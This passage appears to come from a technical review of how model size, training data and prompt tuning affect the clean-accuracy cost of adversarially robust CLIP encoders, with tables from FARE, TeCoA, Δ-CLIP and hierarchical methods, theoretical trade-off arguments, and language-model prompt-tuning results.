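With the same training budget, the larger encoder lost less clean accuracy and gained more robustness, so a weaker defence can't explain its smaller loss. The first and last columns come close to comparing two sizes at the same robust accuracy, which prompt-tuning studies don't do. The smaller encoder trained at 4/255 and the larger one trained at 2/255 are about equally robust to a 4/255 attack. On ImageNet, the smaller encoder lost 11.1 points of clean accuracy and the larger one lost 0.7. On the other datasets, the smaller encoder lost 15.5 points and the larger one lost 6.1. The difference is just as clear in log-odds.

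Patch size remains a confounder, and the training recipe matters too. With a learning rate ten times higher, ViT-B/32's clean accuracy on the 13 datasets was 4.2 points lower. That is more than the 3.5-point difference in accuracy loss between the two model sizes at the same training budget, but much less than the 9.4-point difference at equal robustness, which is the more informative comparison.

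### Newer methods leave less for size to fix

A better training method can also reduce the accuracy loss without a larger encoder. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that TeCoA and FARE encoders resist attacks on specific classes better than attacks on broader ones. An attack that makes the model classify a horse as something other than an equine often changes the specific label too.

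Their method arranges the ImageNet classes in a tree, so that "wolf" sits under "canine" and "canine" under "mammal". Each category in the tree has its own text prompt. For broad categories, the method also averages the vectors of their images. It then places the text and image vectors in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry, with general categories near the centre and specific ones near the edge, where there is far more room. In training, a single perturbation per image has to raise the error at every level of the tree. Level l gets a weight of 1 − l/(L + 1), where L is the number of levels above the specific classes, so errors on the specific classes count most.

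On ViT-B/32 with a budget of 1/255, the hierarchical method lowered average clean accuracy over 15 datasets from 64.9% to 62.1%, while FARE lowered it to 59.7% and TeCoA to 52.6%. It was also the most robust, with 42.7% accuracy under AutoAttack against about 37% for the others. Its clean accuracy depended heavily on its geometry, as the best version in ordinary flat space reached only 57.7%.

These small losses were measured under a weak attack. As the attack budget for training and testing rose from 1/255 to 4/255, the hierarchical method's clean accuracy fell from 62.1% to 38.8%, and its lead over TeCoA shrank from 9.5 points to 1.1.

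Dong and colleagues repeated the 1/255 experiment on a ViT-L encoder. PMG-FT, in the table below, uses the original model to guide the fine-tuning. AoS aligns whole sets of altered images and texts instead of single pairs.

| Method | Clean accuracy, ViT-B → ViT-L | Gain | AutoAttack at 1/255, ViT-B → ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% → 66.4% | 13.8 points | 37.6% → 38.4% |
| PMG-FT | 57.4% → 67.1% | 9.8 points | 38.1% → 38.9% |
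| FARE | 59.7% → 67.7% | 8.0 points | 37.2% → 39.6% |
| AoS | 61.7% → 68.4% | 6.7 points | 42.2% → 43.5% |
| Hierarchical | 62.1% → 68.4% | 6.2 points | 42.7% → 44.3% |

They give no result for an untuned ViT-L, so the loss at that size is unknown. For a rough estimate, *Robust CLIP* reports that ordinary CLIP gains 9.0 points between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 on 13 datasets, 11 of which are among the 15 used here. If the untuned baseline rises by about that much, then on the larger encoder TeCoA loses nearly 5 points less, PMG-FT and FARE lose about the same, and the two best methods lose 2 or 3 points more.

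The prompt-tuning results of Chen and colleagues had a similar pattern, since only APT, the method that lost the most accuracy, clearly benefited from the larger encoder. Size may mainly compensate for crude training, since the best of these five methods beats the worst by 9.5 points of clean accuracy on ViT-B but by only 2.0 on ViT-L.

I would not lean hard on that reading, though, because the larger encoders here gained almost no robustness.

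FARE reached 39.6% on ViT-L against a 1/255 attack. In *Robust CLIP*, a FARE ViT-L/14 reached 43.1% on a similar collection of datasets, against an attack twice as strong. The first ViT-L runs may have had a less suitable training recipe.

### Beyond ViT-L/14

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied FARE to OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 with a budget of 2/255 and compared them with the existing FARE version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. These are the ImageNet results:

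| Encoder | Clean accuracy, before → after FARE | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds | Robust at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 76.4% → 74.7% | 1.7 | 0.09 | 47.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.2% → 76.8% | 0.4 | 0.02 | 48.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.8% → 73.8% | 4.0 | 0.22 | 41.8% |

The improvement from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14 is weak evidence that a larger encoder loses less, because two evaluations of the same encoder differ by almost as much. The figures in *Robust CLIP* give a loss of 0.7 points for the same FARE ViT-L/14, instead of 1.7.

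The larger loss on ViT-g/14 is harder to attribute to chance, but ViT-g/14, the largest encoder, was also trained on only a quarter as many attacked images as ViT-L/14. Training took 20,000 steps of 128 images each for ViT-L/14, about two passes through ImageNet. It took 10,000 steps for ViT-H/14, and 10,000 steps of 64 images each for ViT-g/14.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the smaller batches hurt ViT-g/14. Batch size alone probably doesn't explain its results, because FARE lost only about half a point of clean accuracy on ViT-B/32 when Dong and colleagues cut the batch from 512 images to 128. But those runs lasted ten passes through ImageNet, while the ViT-g/14 run covered only half a pass. ViT-g/14 also ended up less robust than the smaller encoders, so too little training is a more likely explanation than a sharper trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

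On 13 other datasets, the loss grew with size:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy, before → after | Loss in points | Robust at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 71.6% → 66.3% | 5.3 | 41.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.9% → 70.9% | 7.0 | 45.9% |
| ViT-g/14 | 76.9% → 69.0% | 7.9 | 41.7% |

The loss in log-odds, calculated roughly from the averages, rises from 0.25 to 0.37 and 0.40. So there is no improvement even after accounting for the larger models' higher starting accuracy.

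These models also had a robust text encoder, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained to withstand small spelling changes. The text encoder probably doesn't explain why ViT-H/14 lost more accuracy than ViT-L/14, because adding it to the robust image encoder lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 2.1 points for ViT-L/14 and not at all for ViT-H/14.

One dataset, PCAM, accounts for about half of the increase between those two sizes. The task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains cancer, and all the models score close to the 50% that guessing would give. ViT-L/14 happened to gain 6.9 points on it, while ViT-H/14 lost 4.5. Without PCAM, the average losses are about 6.3, 7.2 and 8.3 points, still growing with model size, but more slowly.

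The pretraining data also changes from OpenAI's to LAION-2B between ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14. Only the step from ViT-H/14 to ViT-g/14 keeps the pretraining data fixed, and the shorter training confounds that comparison. The results therefore don't show that larger encoders inevitably lose more accuracy, only that size didn't remove the loss when the adversarial training used ImageNet alone.

### Adversarial training on web-scale data

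A small training set may be the real obstacle. TeCoA and FARE train CLIP for robustness on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images, after it has learned from hundreds of millions or billions. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained Δ-CLIP on attacked images from the start. The images came from DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion image–text pairs from the web, and half of the captions were synthetic.

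The text encoder first learned from clean data and then stayed frozen. The image encoder, a ViT-H/14, went through three stages:

1. It saw 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels, with two attack steps and a budget of 4/255.
2. It saw 512 million samples at 224 by 224 pixels, with three attack steps and the same budget.
3. It saw 128 million samples at 336 by 336 pixels, with four attack steps and a budget of 8/255.

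Starting with small images and few attack steps makes training on this scale feasible. The schedule builds on AdvXL, a 2024 method by Zeyu Wang, Cihang Xie and others that scaled up both the model, to a ViT-g encoder, and the data, to DataComp-1B. AdvXL raised the record for robust ImageNet accuracy by 11.4 points, but because the model and data grew together, the gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

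The next table compares Δ-CLIP with ordinary and fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The attacks have a budget of 4/255. The averages over nine other datasets are calculated from the individual results.

| Encoder | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, nine other datasets | Robust, ImageNet | Robust, nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 76.6% | 72.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
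| TeCoA ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 74.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% | 23.3% |
| FARE ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 70.8% | 56.6% | 35.4% | 23.8% |
| Δ-CLIP ViT-H/14, 336 pixels | 74.8% | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.3% |

Δ-CLIP more than doubles the robust accuracy of the fine-tuned encoders on the nine datasets and matches ordinary CLIP on clean images. On Stanford Cars, it classified 91.7% of clean images and 88.0% of attacked ones correctly, compared with 63.8% and 12.7% for the FARE encoder.

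Wang and colleagues conclude that their models gain robustness with little or no loss of clean accuracy. But the ordinary models in their comparison are all ViT-L/14, with about half as many image-encoder parameters as Δ-CLIP. OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, an ordinary model of the same size as Δ-CLIP, scores 78.0% on ImageNet according to Cherti and colleagues, 3.2 points more than Δ-CLIP. On the nine other datasets, it scores about 79.5% based on the results of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, or 6.5 points more.

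The training data differ in that comparison, so it could be unfair to Δ-CLIP. But in 2023, Samir Gadre and colleagues released DataComp-1B and trained an ordinary ViT-L/14 on it, which scored 79.2% on ImageNet, 4.4 points above Δ-CLIP. That model had a smaller encoder and used lower-resolution images, although it trained on about twice as many samples. Δ-CLIP therefore probably loses some clean accuracy to robustness, and comparing it with weaker models hides the loss.

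EuroSAT accounts for about 60% of Δ-CLIP's shortfall from the ordinary ViT-H/14 on the nine datasets. On the other eight, the average shortfall is about 3 points. Δ-CLIP scored 37.8% on clean EuroSAT images. Under attack it scored 5.0%, which is worse than guessing among the ten classes. Every robust encoder described above does badly on EuroSAT, so neither size nor web-scale training has solved this.

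### Is it size or data?

Comparing Δ-CLIP with the FARE version of ViT-H/14 comes closest to testing the effect of the training data at a fixed model size. On the same nine datasets, the FARE encoder averages about 70.6% on clean images and Δ-CLIP 73.0%, even though Δ-CLIP was trained against stronger attacks, which usually lowers clean accuracy. The broader training seems to have produced more robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

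However, Δ-CLIP's training was larger as well as broader, with about 4,500 times as many attacked samples as the FARE encoder's (5.76 billion against about 1.28 million). The two also differ in training objective, captions and image resolution, and the FARE figures include the robust text encoder. This comparison therefore can't show whether the variety of the images or their number made the difference. A cleaner test would train the same encoder twice, once on attacked ImageNet images and once on an equal number of attacked web images.

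Only the comparisons between FARE encoders of different sizes hold the adversarial training data fixed. They show a clear benefit in moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, but no consistent benefit across datasets from larger encoders. Wang and colleagues report only one size of Δ-CLIP, so their results can't show whether a larger model loses less accuracy when the training data are already broad.

### Why prompts may behave differently

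Tuning an encoder's weights allows far larger changes to the model than tuning a prompt does, and the two approaches usually train on different labels as well. On ViT-B/32, Zhang and colleagues found an average clean accuracy of 69.1% for NAP-Tuning, which freezes the encoder, and 36.8% for TeCoA, which tunes it. At first sight, freezing the encoder seems to preserve much more accuracy.

Much of that difference probably comes from the labels. NAP-Tuning learned from 16 labelled images per class on each dataset, whereas TeCoA normally learns only from ImageNet. TeCoA does better on ImageNet itself, where both methods have labels. NAP-Tuning lost 13.1 points there compared with the hand-crafted prompt and scored 20.9% under AutoAttack at 1/255. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, TeCoA lost 0.4 points on ImageNet and scored 39.1% under the same kind of attack, but it had the advantage of being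 able to learn from the full training set.

The TeCoA baseline's accuracy also varies between laboratories. Dong and colleagues tested it on ten of the eleven datasets that Zhang and colleagues use, and its clean accuracy averaged 45.4%. Even a score of zero on the missing dataset would leave the average at about 41%, above the 36.8% that Zhang and colleagues report.

A fairer comparison keeps the training images, labels and objective the same and changes only which parameters are trained. Dong and colleagues did this on ViT-B/32 by training 100 vectors in the image encoder while keeping its weights frozen. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, both averaged over 15 datasets. Untuned CLIP scores 64.9% on the clean images.

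| Objective and budget | Weights tuned | Visual prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 1/255 | 52.6% / 37.6% | 51.0% / 30.3% |
| FARE, 1/255 | 59.7% / 37.2% | 52.8% / 30.6% |
| Hierarchical, 1/255 | 62.1% / 42.7% | 54.7% / 32.3% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 37.7% / 13.0% | 26.8% / 7.2% |
| Hierarchical, 4/255 | 38.8% / 14.7% | 28.4% / 9.3% |

In every row, prompts lost more clean accuracy and gained less robustness than tuned weights did. For the hierarchical method at 1/255, clean accuracy fell 10.2 points with prompts and 2.8 with tuned weights. Doubling the prompt length from 100 vectors to 200 added only 0.2 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of robust accuracy.

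A large encoder that loses little accuracy when its weights are tuned could therefore lose more when only prompts are tuned. Weight tuning can adapt all of a larger model's extra parameters to attacked images, but prompt tuning leaves them fixed. A larger frozen encoder might still respond better to the same prompts, but these visual-prompt results cover only ViT-B/32.

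## Why might a larger model lose less accuracy?

The best-known explanation is capacity. Robust classification may need more adjustable parameters, and larger models have more of them. This fits experiments that tune an encoder's weights, but it hardly applies to prompt tuning, which leaves the extra parameters frozen. Two other explanations apply better to prompt tuning. A larger encoder may need fewer labelled images to learn a robust prompt, or it may separate classes by wider margins, so that the same change to the text vectors alters fewer predictions. The loss may also be inherent in the task, in which case no model could avoid it.

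### A task where size cannot help

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

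If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, the average moves to −0.03y and its accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so the same attack can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points.

After the attack, an example whose strong feature is correct looks the same as an unattacked example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Any classifier must give both the same answer, and the attacked example is 19 times as common (95% against 5%). Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, or 19% at 99% clean accuracy. The proof covers every classifier, so neither a larger model nor more data would raise this limit.

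Real images contain something like these weak features. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) found directions that account for only a tiny share of the variation between CIFAR-10 images but still allow accurate classification. A robust classifier can't rely on them, because a small perturbation can overwrite them.

When the encoder is frozen, a text prompt can use only the features that the encoder computes, but a larger encoder might compute a more reliable robust feature from the same pixels. If that feature were right 98% of the time instead of 95%, the trade-off in the example would still be unavoidable, but the loss would shrink from 4.9 points to 1.9.

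### Do real classes overlap?

The example works because its two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes don't overlap. In CIFAR-10's training set, any two images with different labels differ by at least 54/255 in some pixel value, while the usual attack budget is 8/255. Across four datasets, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest such difference was 3 to 36 times the usual budget.

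If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfect against any attack smaller than r. An attacked image stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer doesn't change. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods.

Their measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sample from the overlapping task above, on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two examples almost always differ by more than 4 on at least one feature, far more than the attack budget of 0.06. Distances between sampled images therefore don't show whether the underlying classes overlap, and Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee perfect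 accuracy on new images.

Human vision is better evidence, because people don't notice these perturbations. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) conclude from this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that at least one accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues note, however, that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use fragile features that people ignore.

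### The capacity argument

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) argues that a model needs more capacity to resist attacks. A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the small squares around them, which show how far an attacker can move each point. Separating the squares takes a more complicated boundary, and therefore a more flexible model.

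They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network. The smallest networks could learn the task from clean images, but when trained on PGD attacks, they gave the same answer for every image. As capacity grew, the error on attacked images fell.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proves that on some tasks, simple classifiers can be accurate but not robust, while more complex ones can be both. On such tasks, a larger model would remove the trade-off.

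Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST. With the strongest setting of TRADES, the smaller network scored 97.5% on clean test images, 1.7 points less than with ordinary training. It did no better on its training images, which suggests that it lacked capacity. The larger network scored 99.6%, no less than with ordinary training.

But a network can have enough capacity to fit its training data robustly and still lose accuracy because it generalises less well. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 95.2% to 87.3%, although the network classified every training image correctly, even under attack.

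Size alone does not make a model robust. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin and colleagues varied a network from half to twice its normal size. Robustness rose with size when they used adversarial training, with some exceptions under multi-step attacks. Without it, the largest networks were less robust than medium-sized ones. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that widening an ordinary network made its gradients smaller, which helped against gradient-based attacks but not against a stronger optimisation-based attack. Similarly, the larger CLIP model's advantage with hand-crafted prompts disappeared when AutoAttack replaced PGD.

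### How many parameters does robustness need?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned the capacity argument into a formula. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions so closely that it also fits some of the noise in their labels. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

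L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but the resulting function may be very steep. Fitting the data smoothly, with an L that does not grow with n or d, takes about nd parameters.

The proof is a counting argument that assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any smooth function nearly constant over most of the data. The chance that a given smooth function fits n random labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². The theorem also requires noisy labels and weights of reasonable size.

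In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust models for ImageNet need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They multiply the number of images, 14 million, by the effective dimension (the number of ways in which images vary), which they assume is in the thousands. They also cite an estimate of only about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. The FARE encoders were trained on about 1.3 million images, so the same formula gives about 50 million parameters if the effective dimension is 40 and 2.6 billion if it is 2,000. ViT-B/32's image encoder has 88 million parameters, which is enough for the first estimate but about 30 times too few for the second.

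The requirement may also be much lower for data without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu et al., 2022) suggests that about n parameters may be enough on general distributions. For 1.3 million images, even ViT-B/32 has nearly 70 times that many. The paper also proves a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), which does not depend on p. With those images and 40 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only about 1.4.

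None of these bounds directly predicts a loss of clean accuracy, because they relate smoothness to how well a model fits its training data. Bubeck and Sellke called the link to robust test error a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) establishes part of that link by showing that if a model fits the noise and is smooth enough for the size of the attack, its error on attacked images must be higher on test data than on training data. This result concerns robust error, so it doesn't explain why clean accuracy falls.

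In prompt tuning, p counts only the parameters that tuning changes. Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 would lower the minimum L by a factor of 1.9 if p counted the whole image encoder, but by a factor of only 1.2 if p counts just a 16-vector prompt. Such a small prompt probably can't fit the label noise in a large dataset at all, in which case the bound does not apply. The capacity argument is more relevant to the adversarial training that makes an encoder robust before prompt tuning starts.

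### Too few training images

Training on extra, correctly labelled examples can make a model worse, even when a perfect model exists. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give a small example. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 1. Among the rules that fit, the learner picks the one with the smallest weights, which is y = x₃.

If we add the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0), also with y = 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples give y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃. This splits the weight between x₁ and x₂, although x₂ is irrelevant. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

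Adversarial training adds examples in a similar way. The problem arises when a model has more freedom than the data can constrain. More data would solve it, and so would features that all vary equally, but more parameters would not.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether more training data reduces the loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when images were scarce but lowered it as the dataset grew. Raghunathan and colleagues saw no such loss on MNIST and attribute the difference to how they initialised the network.

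In extreme cases, learning a robust classifier takes an impractical amount of data. Prach and Lampert construct a task with 27 features for a training set of a million examples. The first 26 features are robust and determine the label through an arbitrary table of 67 million entries. The last feature is tiny and reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can read the last feature, but a robust one has to learn the table, and a million examples cover at most 1.5% of it. On average over such tables, no learning algorithm can reach 51% robust accuracy, whatever the size of the model.

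This explanation applies directly to frozen encoders. EuroSAT has ten classes, so training on 16 images per class leaves 160 images to fit a prompt with at least 8,192 adjustable numbers. A larger encoder could help if its pretraining made the useful features easier to find, because the prompt could then be trained on fewer examples.

Other methods reduce the accuracy loss without a larger model. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels extra images, and the robust model learns from those labels too. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) prove that this removes the loss entirely in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over standard adversarial training at every size of labelled dataset they tried. CAPT and APD similarly use predictions on clean images to guide a robust prompt. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues added dropout, which randomly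 switches off parts of a network during training, to a version of self-training that uses only labelled data. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout cut the loss of clean accuracy from 3.5 points to 1.5 and raised robust accuracy by almost 4 points.

A recent analysis of vision transformers also gives data a larger role than size. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, ask when a model can fit its training data almost perfectly under attack and still do well on new images. In their simplified images, one patch contains a class signal of strength μ and the others contain only noise. N is the number of training images, and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. They find three regimes:

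- If the attack is small compared with μ and N·SNR² is above a certain constant, the model learns to attend to the signal, and both its clean and its robust error can be close to zero.
- If the attack is larger but still weaker than μ, the attention layer stops learning and the model behaves like a linear one. It can still succeed, but it needs more images or a clearer signal, and longer training.
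- If the attack is at least as strong as μ, every classifier gets at least a quarter of attacked images wrong.

The proof requires a minimum model width, but the error bounds do not improve beyond it. The analysis also assumes that all the attention weights are trained from a random start, so it does not cover a frozen encoder. The closest analogue in it to a larger CLIP would be a stronger signal rather than more capacity.

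### Wider margins

The margin argument is the only one here that relies on the encoder staying frozen. Take two classes whose text vectors lie at angles of +α and −α from the boundary between them, and an image of class 1 at an angle of β from that boundary, all in one plane. The image's margin, measured in cosine similarity, is

m = cos(β − α) − cos(β + α) = 2 sin α sin β

Suppose robust tuning rotates both text vectors by φ towards the images of class 1. The boundary rotates with them, and the margin becomes 2 sin α sin(β − φ). The model then misclassifies every class-1 image with β between 0 and φ, all of which it classified correctly before. If a larger encoder places fewer class-1 images within φ of the original boundary, the same rotation causes fewer of these errors.

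The invented encoders below show what happens to class 1 after a rotation of 1°. The angles follow the logistic distribution introduced earlier.

| | Smaller encoder | Larger encoder, higher mean angle | Larger encoder, all angles doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean angle and spread | 3° and 1° | 5° and 1° | 6° and 2° |
| Accuracy before rotation | 95.3% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy after rotation | 88.1% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
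| Loss in points | 7.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Loss in log-odds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

(Class 2 gains from the rotation, but by less than class 1 loses.)

Raising the mean angle reduces the loss in points but not in log-odds, so it only reproduces the ceiling effect. The loss in log-odds is the rotation of the text vectors, φ, divided by the spread of the images. It shrinks only if the larger encoder spreads the images more widely or its text vectors need less rotation. They might need less if the image vectors move less under attack, but that smaller movement could be due to the encoder's adversarial training and not its size.

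Measured in log-odds, APT's accuracy loss on new classes fell between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, as expected if the spread widens or the rotation shrinks, but FAP's rose. The prompt-tuning results therefore don't settle whether either happens.

### Why longer prompts may not help

Varying the length of AdvPT's prompt from 1 to 50 vectors had little effect on results for the Pets dataset, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the number of adjustable parameters was not limiting the method. If capacity were the main obstacle, longer prompts should have made the model more robust.

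That conclusion is too broad, partly because the attack did not use the learned prompt. Extra prompt vectors can also do only a limited amount, because a text prompt affects the prediction only through one text vector per class. For the 37 breeds in Pets, ViT-B/16 produces 37 vectors of 512 entries, so the classifier has 18,944 numbers. A prompt of 50 vectors already has more adjustable numbers than that, 25,600. A longer prompt still produces a linear classifier that receives the same distorted image vectors.

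In later work on NAP-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary prompts have too little capacity, and they add small networks inside both encoders. Robustness improved greatly, which suggests that the location of the capacity matters more than the amount.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 are good candidates for a test because their pretraining matched. Researchers could give all three the same adversarial fine-tuning and choose versions with similar robust accuracy under a hand-crafted prompt. They would then freeze each encoder and tune one prompt on clean images and another on attacked images, with the same labels for both.

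The outcome to compare is the loss in log-odds between the two prompts, at equal gains in robust accuracy under an adaptive AutoAttack. Repeating the test with more labelled images, and with larger trainable modules inside the image encoder, would separate the explanations:

| Cause of the loss | More labelled images | Larger trainable modules | Larger frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict within the task | No change | No change | No change |
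| Too few images | Smaller loss | Little change, or a larger loss | Smaller loss, mainly when images are few |
| Too little trainable capacity | Little change | Smaller loss | Little change |
| Narrow margins | Little change | Little change | Smaller loss, however many images |

More than one cause may contribute, so the size of each effect matters as well as its direction. To test the margin explanation, researchers should also record how far robust tuning lowers each clean image's margin and how widely the margins vary. If the average drop divided by the spread accounts for the difference in accuracy loss between encoders, margins are enough to explain it. Researchers could start with the robust ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 encoders that Chen and colleagues used, and would only have to tune the missing clean prompts.

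## Do language models show the same pattern?

Language models show the same pattern only in part. The idea that prompt tuning improves with size comes from language models, where the accuracy lost by tuning a prompt instead of the whole model disappears at about 11 billion parameters. But nobody attacked the models in that research. The experiments that included attacks changed the models' weights, and they don't show that larger models lose less clean accuracy when made robust. In the experiment with the widest range of sizes, models of every size lost almost no clean accuracy.

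Language-model researchers use "robustness" to mean coping with at least three things. Adversarial text is text that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake, much like the attacked images in CLIP research. Rewording means giving the same instruction in different words, with no attacker involved. Domain shift means the task stays the same but the text comes from a new source, such as textbooks instead of Wikipedia.

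### Learned prompts catch up with full tuning

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put learned vectors in front of the input to T5, a family of Google language models, and trained only those vectors, much as CoOp does with CLIP's text encoder. They tested five sizes of T5 (77 million, 248 million, 783 million, 2.8 billion and 11.1 billion parameters) on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks.

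Full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, did better than prompt tuning on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11.1 billion parameters, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning with about 27,000 times fewer trained parameters. The largest model did well even with a single learned vector, while most of the smaller ones needed more.

However, the trend depended on suitable pretraining. T5 originally learned to fill in missing stretches of text, and Lester and colleagues got their main results only after training it further to continue ordinary text. Without this extra training, the smallest model beat the next three sizes, which on many tasks never learned to produce a valid answer.

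Later work mostly agrees about plain prompt tuning. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey, also says it catches up at about 10 billion parameters. *Efficient and Effective Prompt Tuning via Prompt Decomposition and Compressed Outer Product* (2025) calls it weak on smaller models and reports that a better-designed prompt improved results by 7% to 9% on three T5 models of 60 to 770 million parameters. *Efficient Prompt Tuning by Multi-Space Projection and Prompt Fusion* (2024) reports that accuracy rises across the same three sizes and presents this as agreement with Lester and colleagues. This is weaker support, because accuracy can rise with size for every method without the gap between methods closing.

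Model size may matter mainly when the prompt is shallow. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) reports that P-Tuning v2, which inserts prompt vectors at every layer instead of only at the input, performs about as well as full tuning from 330 million to 10 billion parameters, though it can fall short on some tasks that label each word. Prompt depth is therefore a reason for care with the CLIP comparisons in which image prompts covered a smaller share of the larger encoder's layers.

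*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) asks why anyone should tune prompts when methods such as LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights, work as well or better. But *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) still cites the original finding as a reason its own experiments are limited, since they used only models of about 400 million parameters.

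The finding suggests that freezing CLIP may hurt performance less as its encoders grow. Visual prompts lost more clean accuracy than tuned weights did on ViT-B/32, an image encoder with only 88 million parameters, and plain prompts also do badly in T5 at that size. But the accuracy lost to robustness is the difference between two prompts on the same frozen model, so it stays the same if a larger model improves both equally.

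### Learned prompts under domain shift

Lester and colleagues also tested whether learned prompts generalize better to text from new sources. They tuned T5 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested it on six other question-answering datasets. The scores are F1, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Test set | Full tuning | Learned prompt | Difference |
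|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (used in tuning) | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE (school exams) | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE (Wikipedia) | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP (Wikipedia) | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

The prompt was 2.0 points ahead of full tuning on average over the six new datasets, but the whole lead came from TextbookQA. On the other five, the prompt was 0.1 points behind on average. A second test measured how well each method recognised paraphrases. When both were tuned on questions from Quora and tested on sentences from the news, the prompt was 3.2 points more accurate. When they were tuned on the news sentences and tested on the Quora questions, its lead was only 0.5 points.

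Lester and colleagues suggest that a frozen model can't memorise the quirks of one dataset as easily as a retrained one. That is plausible, and it doesn't contradict the finding that APT harms CLIP's accuracy on new classes, because the CLIP experiments compared a learned prompt with a hand-crafted one, while Lester and colleagues compared a learned prompt with retraining the entire model. Neither of their domain-shift tests compares model sizes.

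### Attacks that add text

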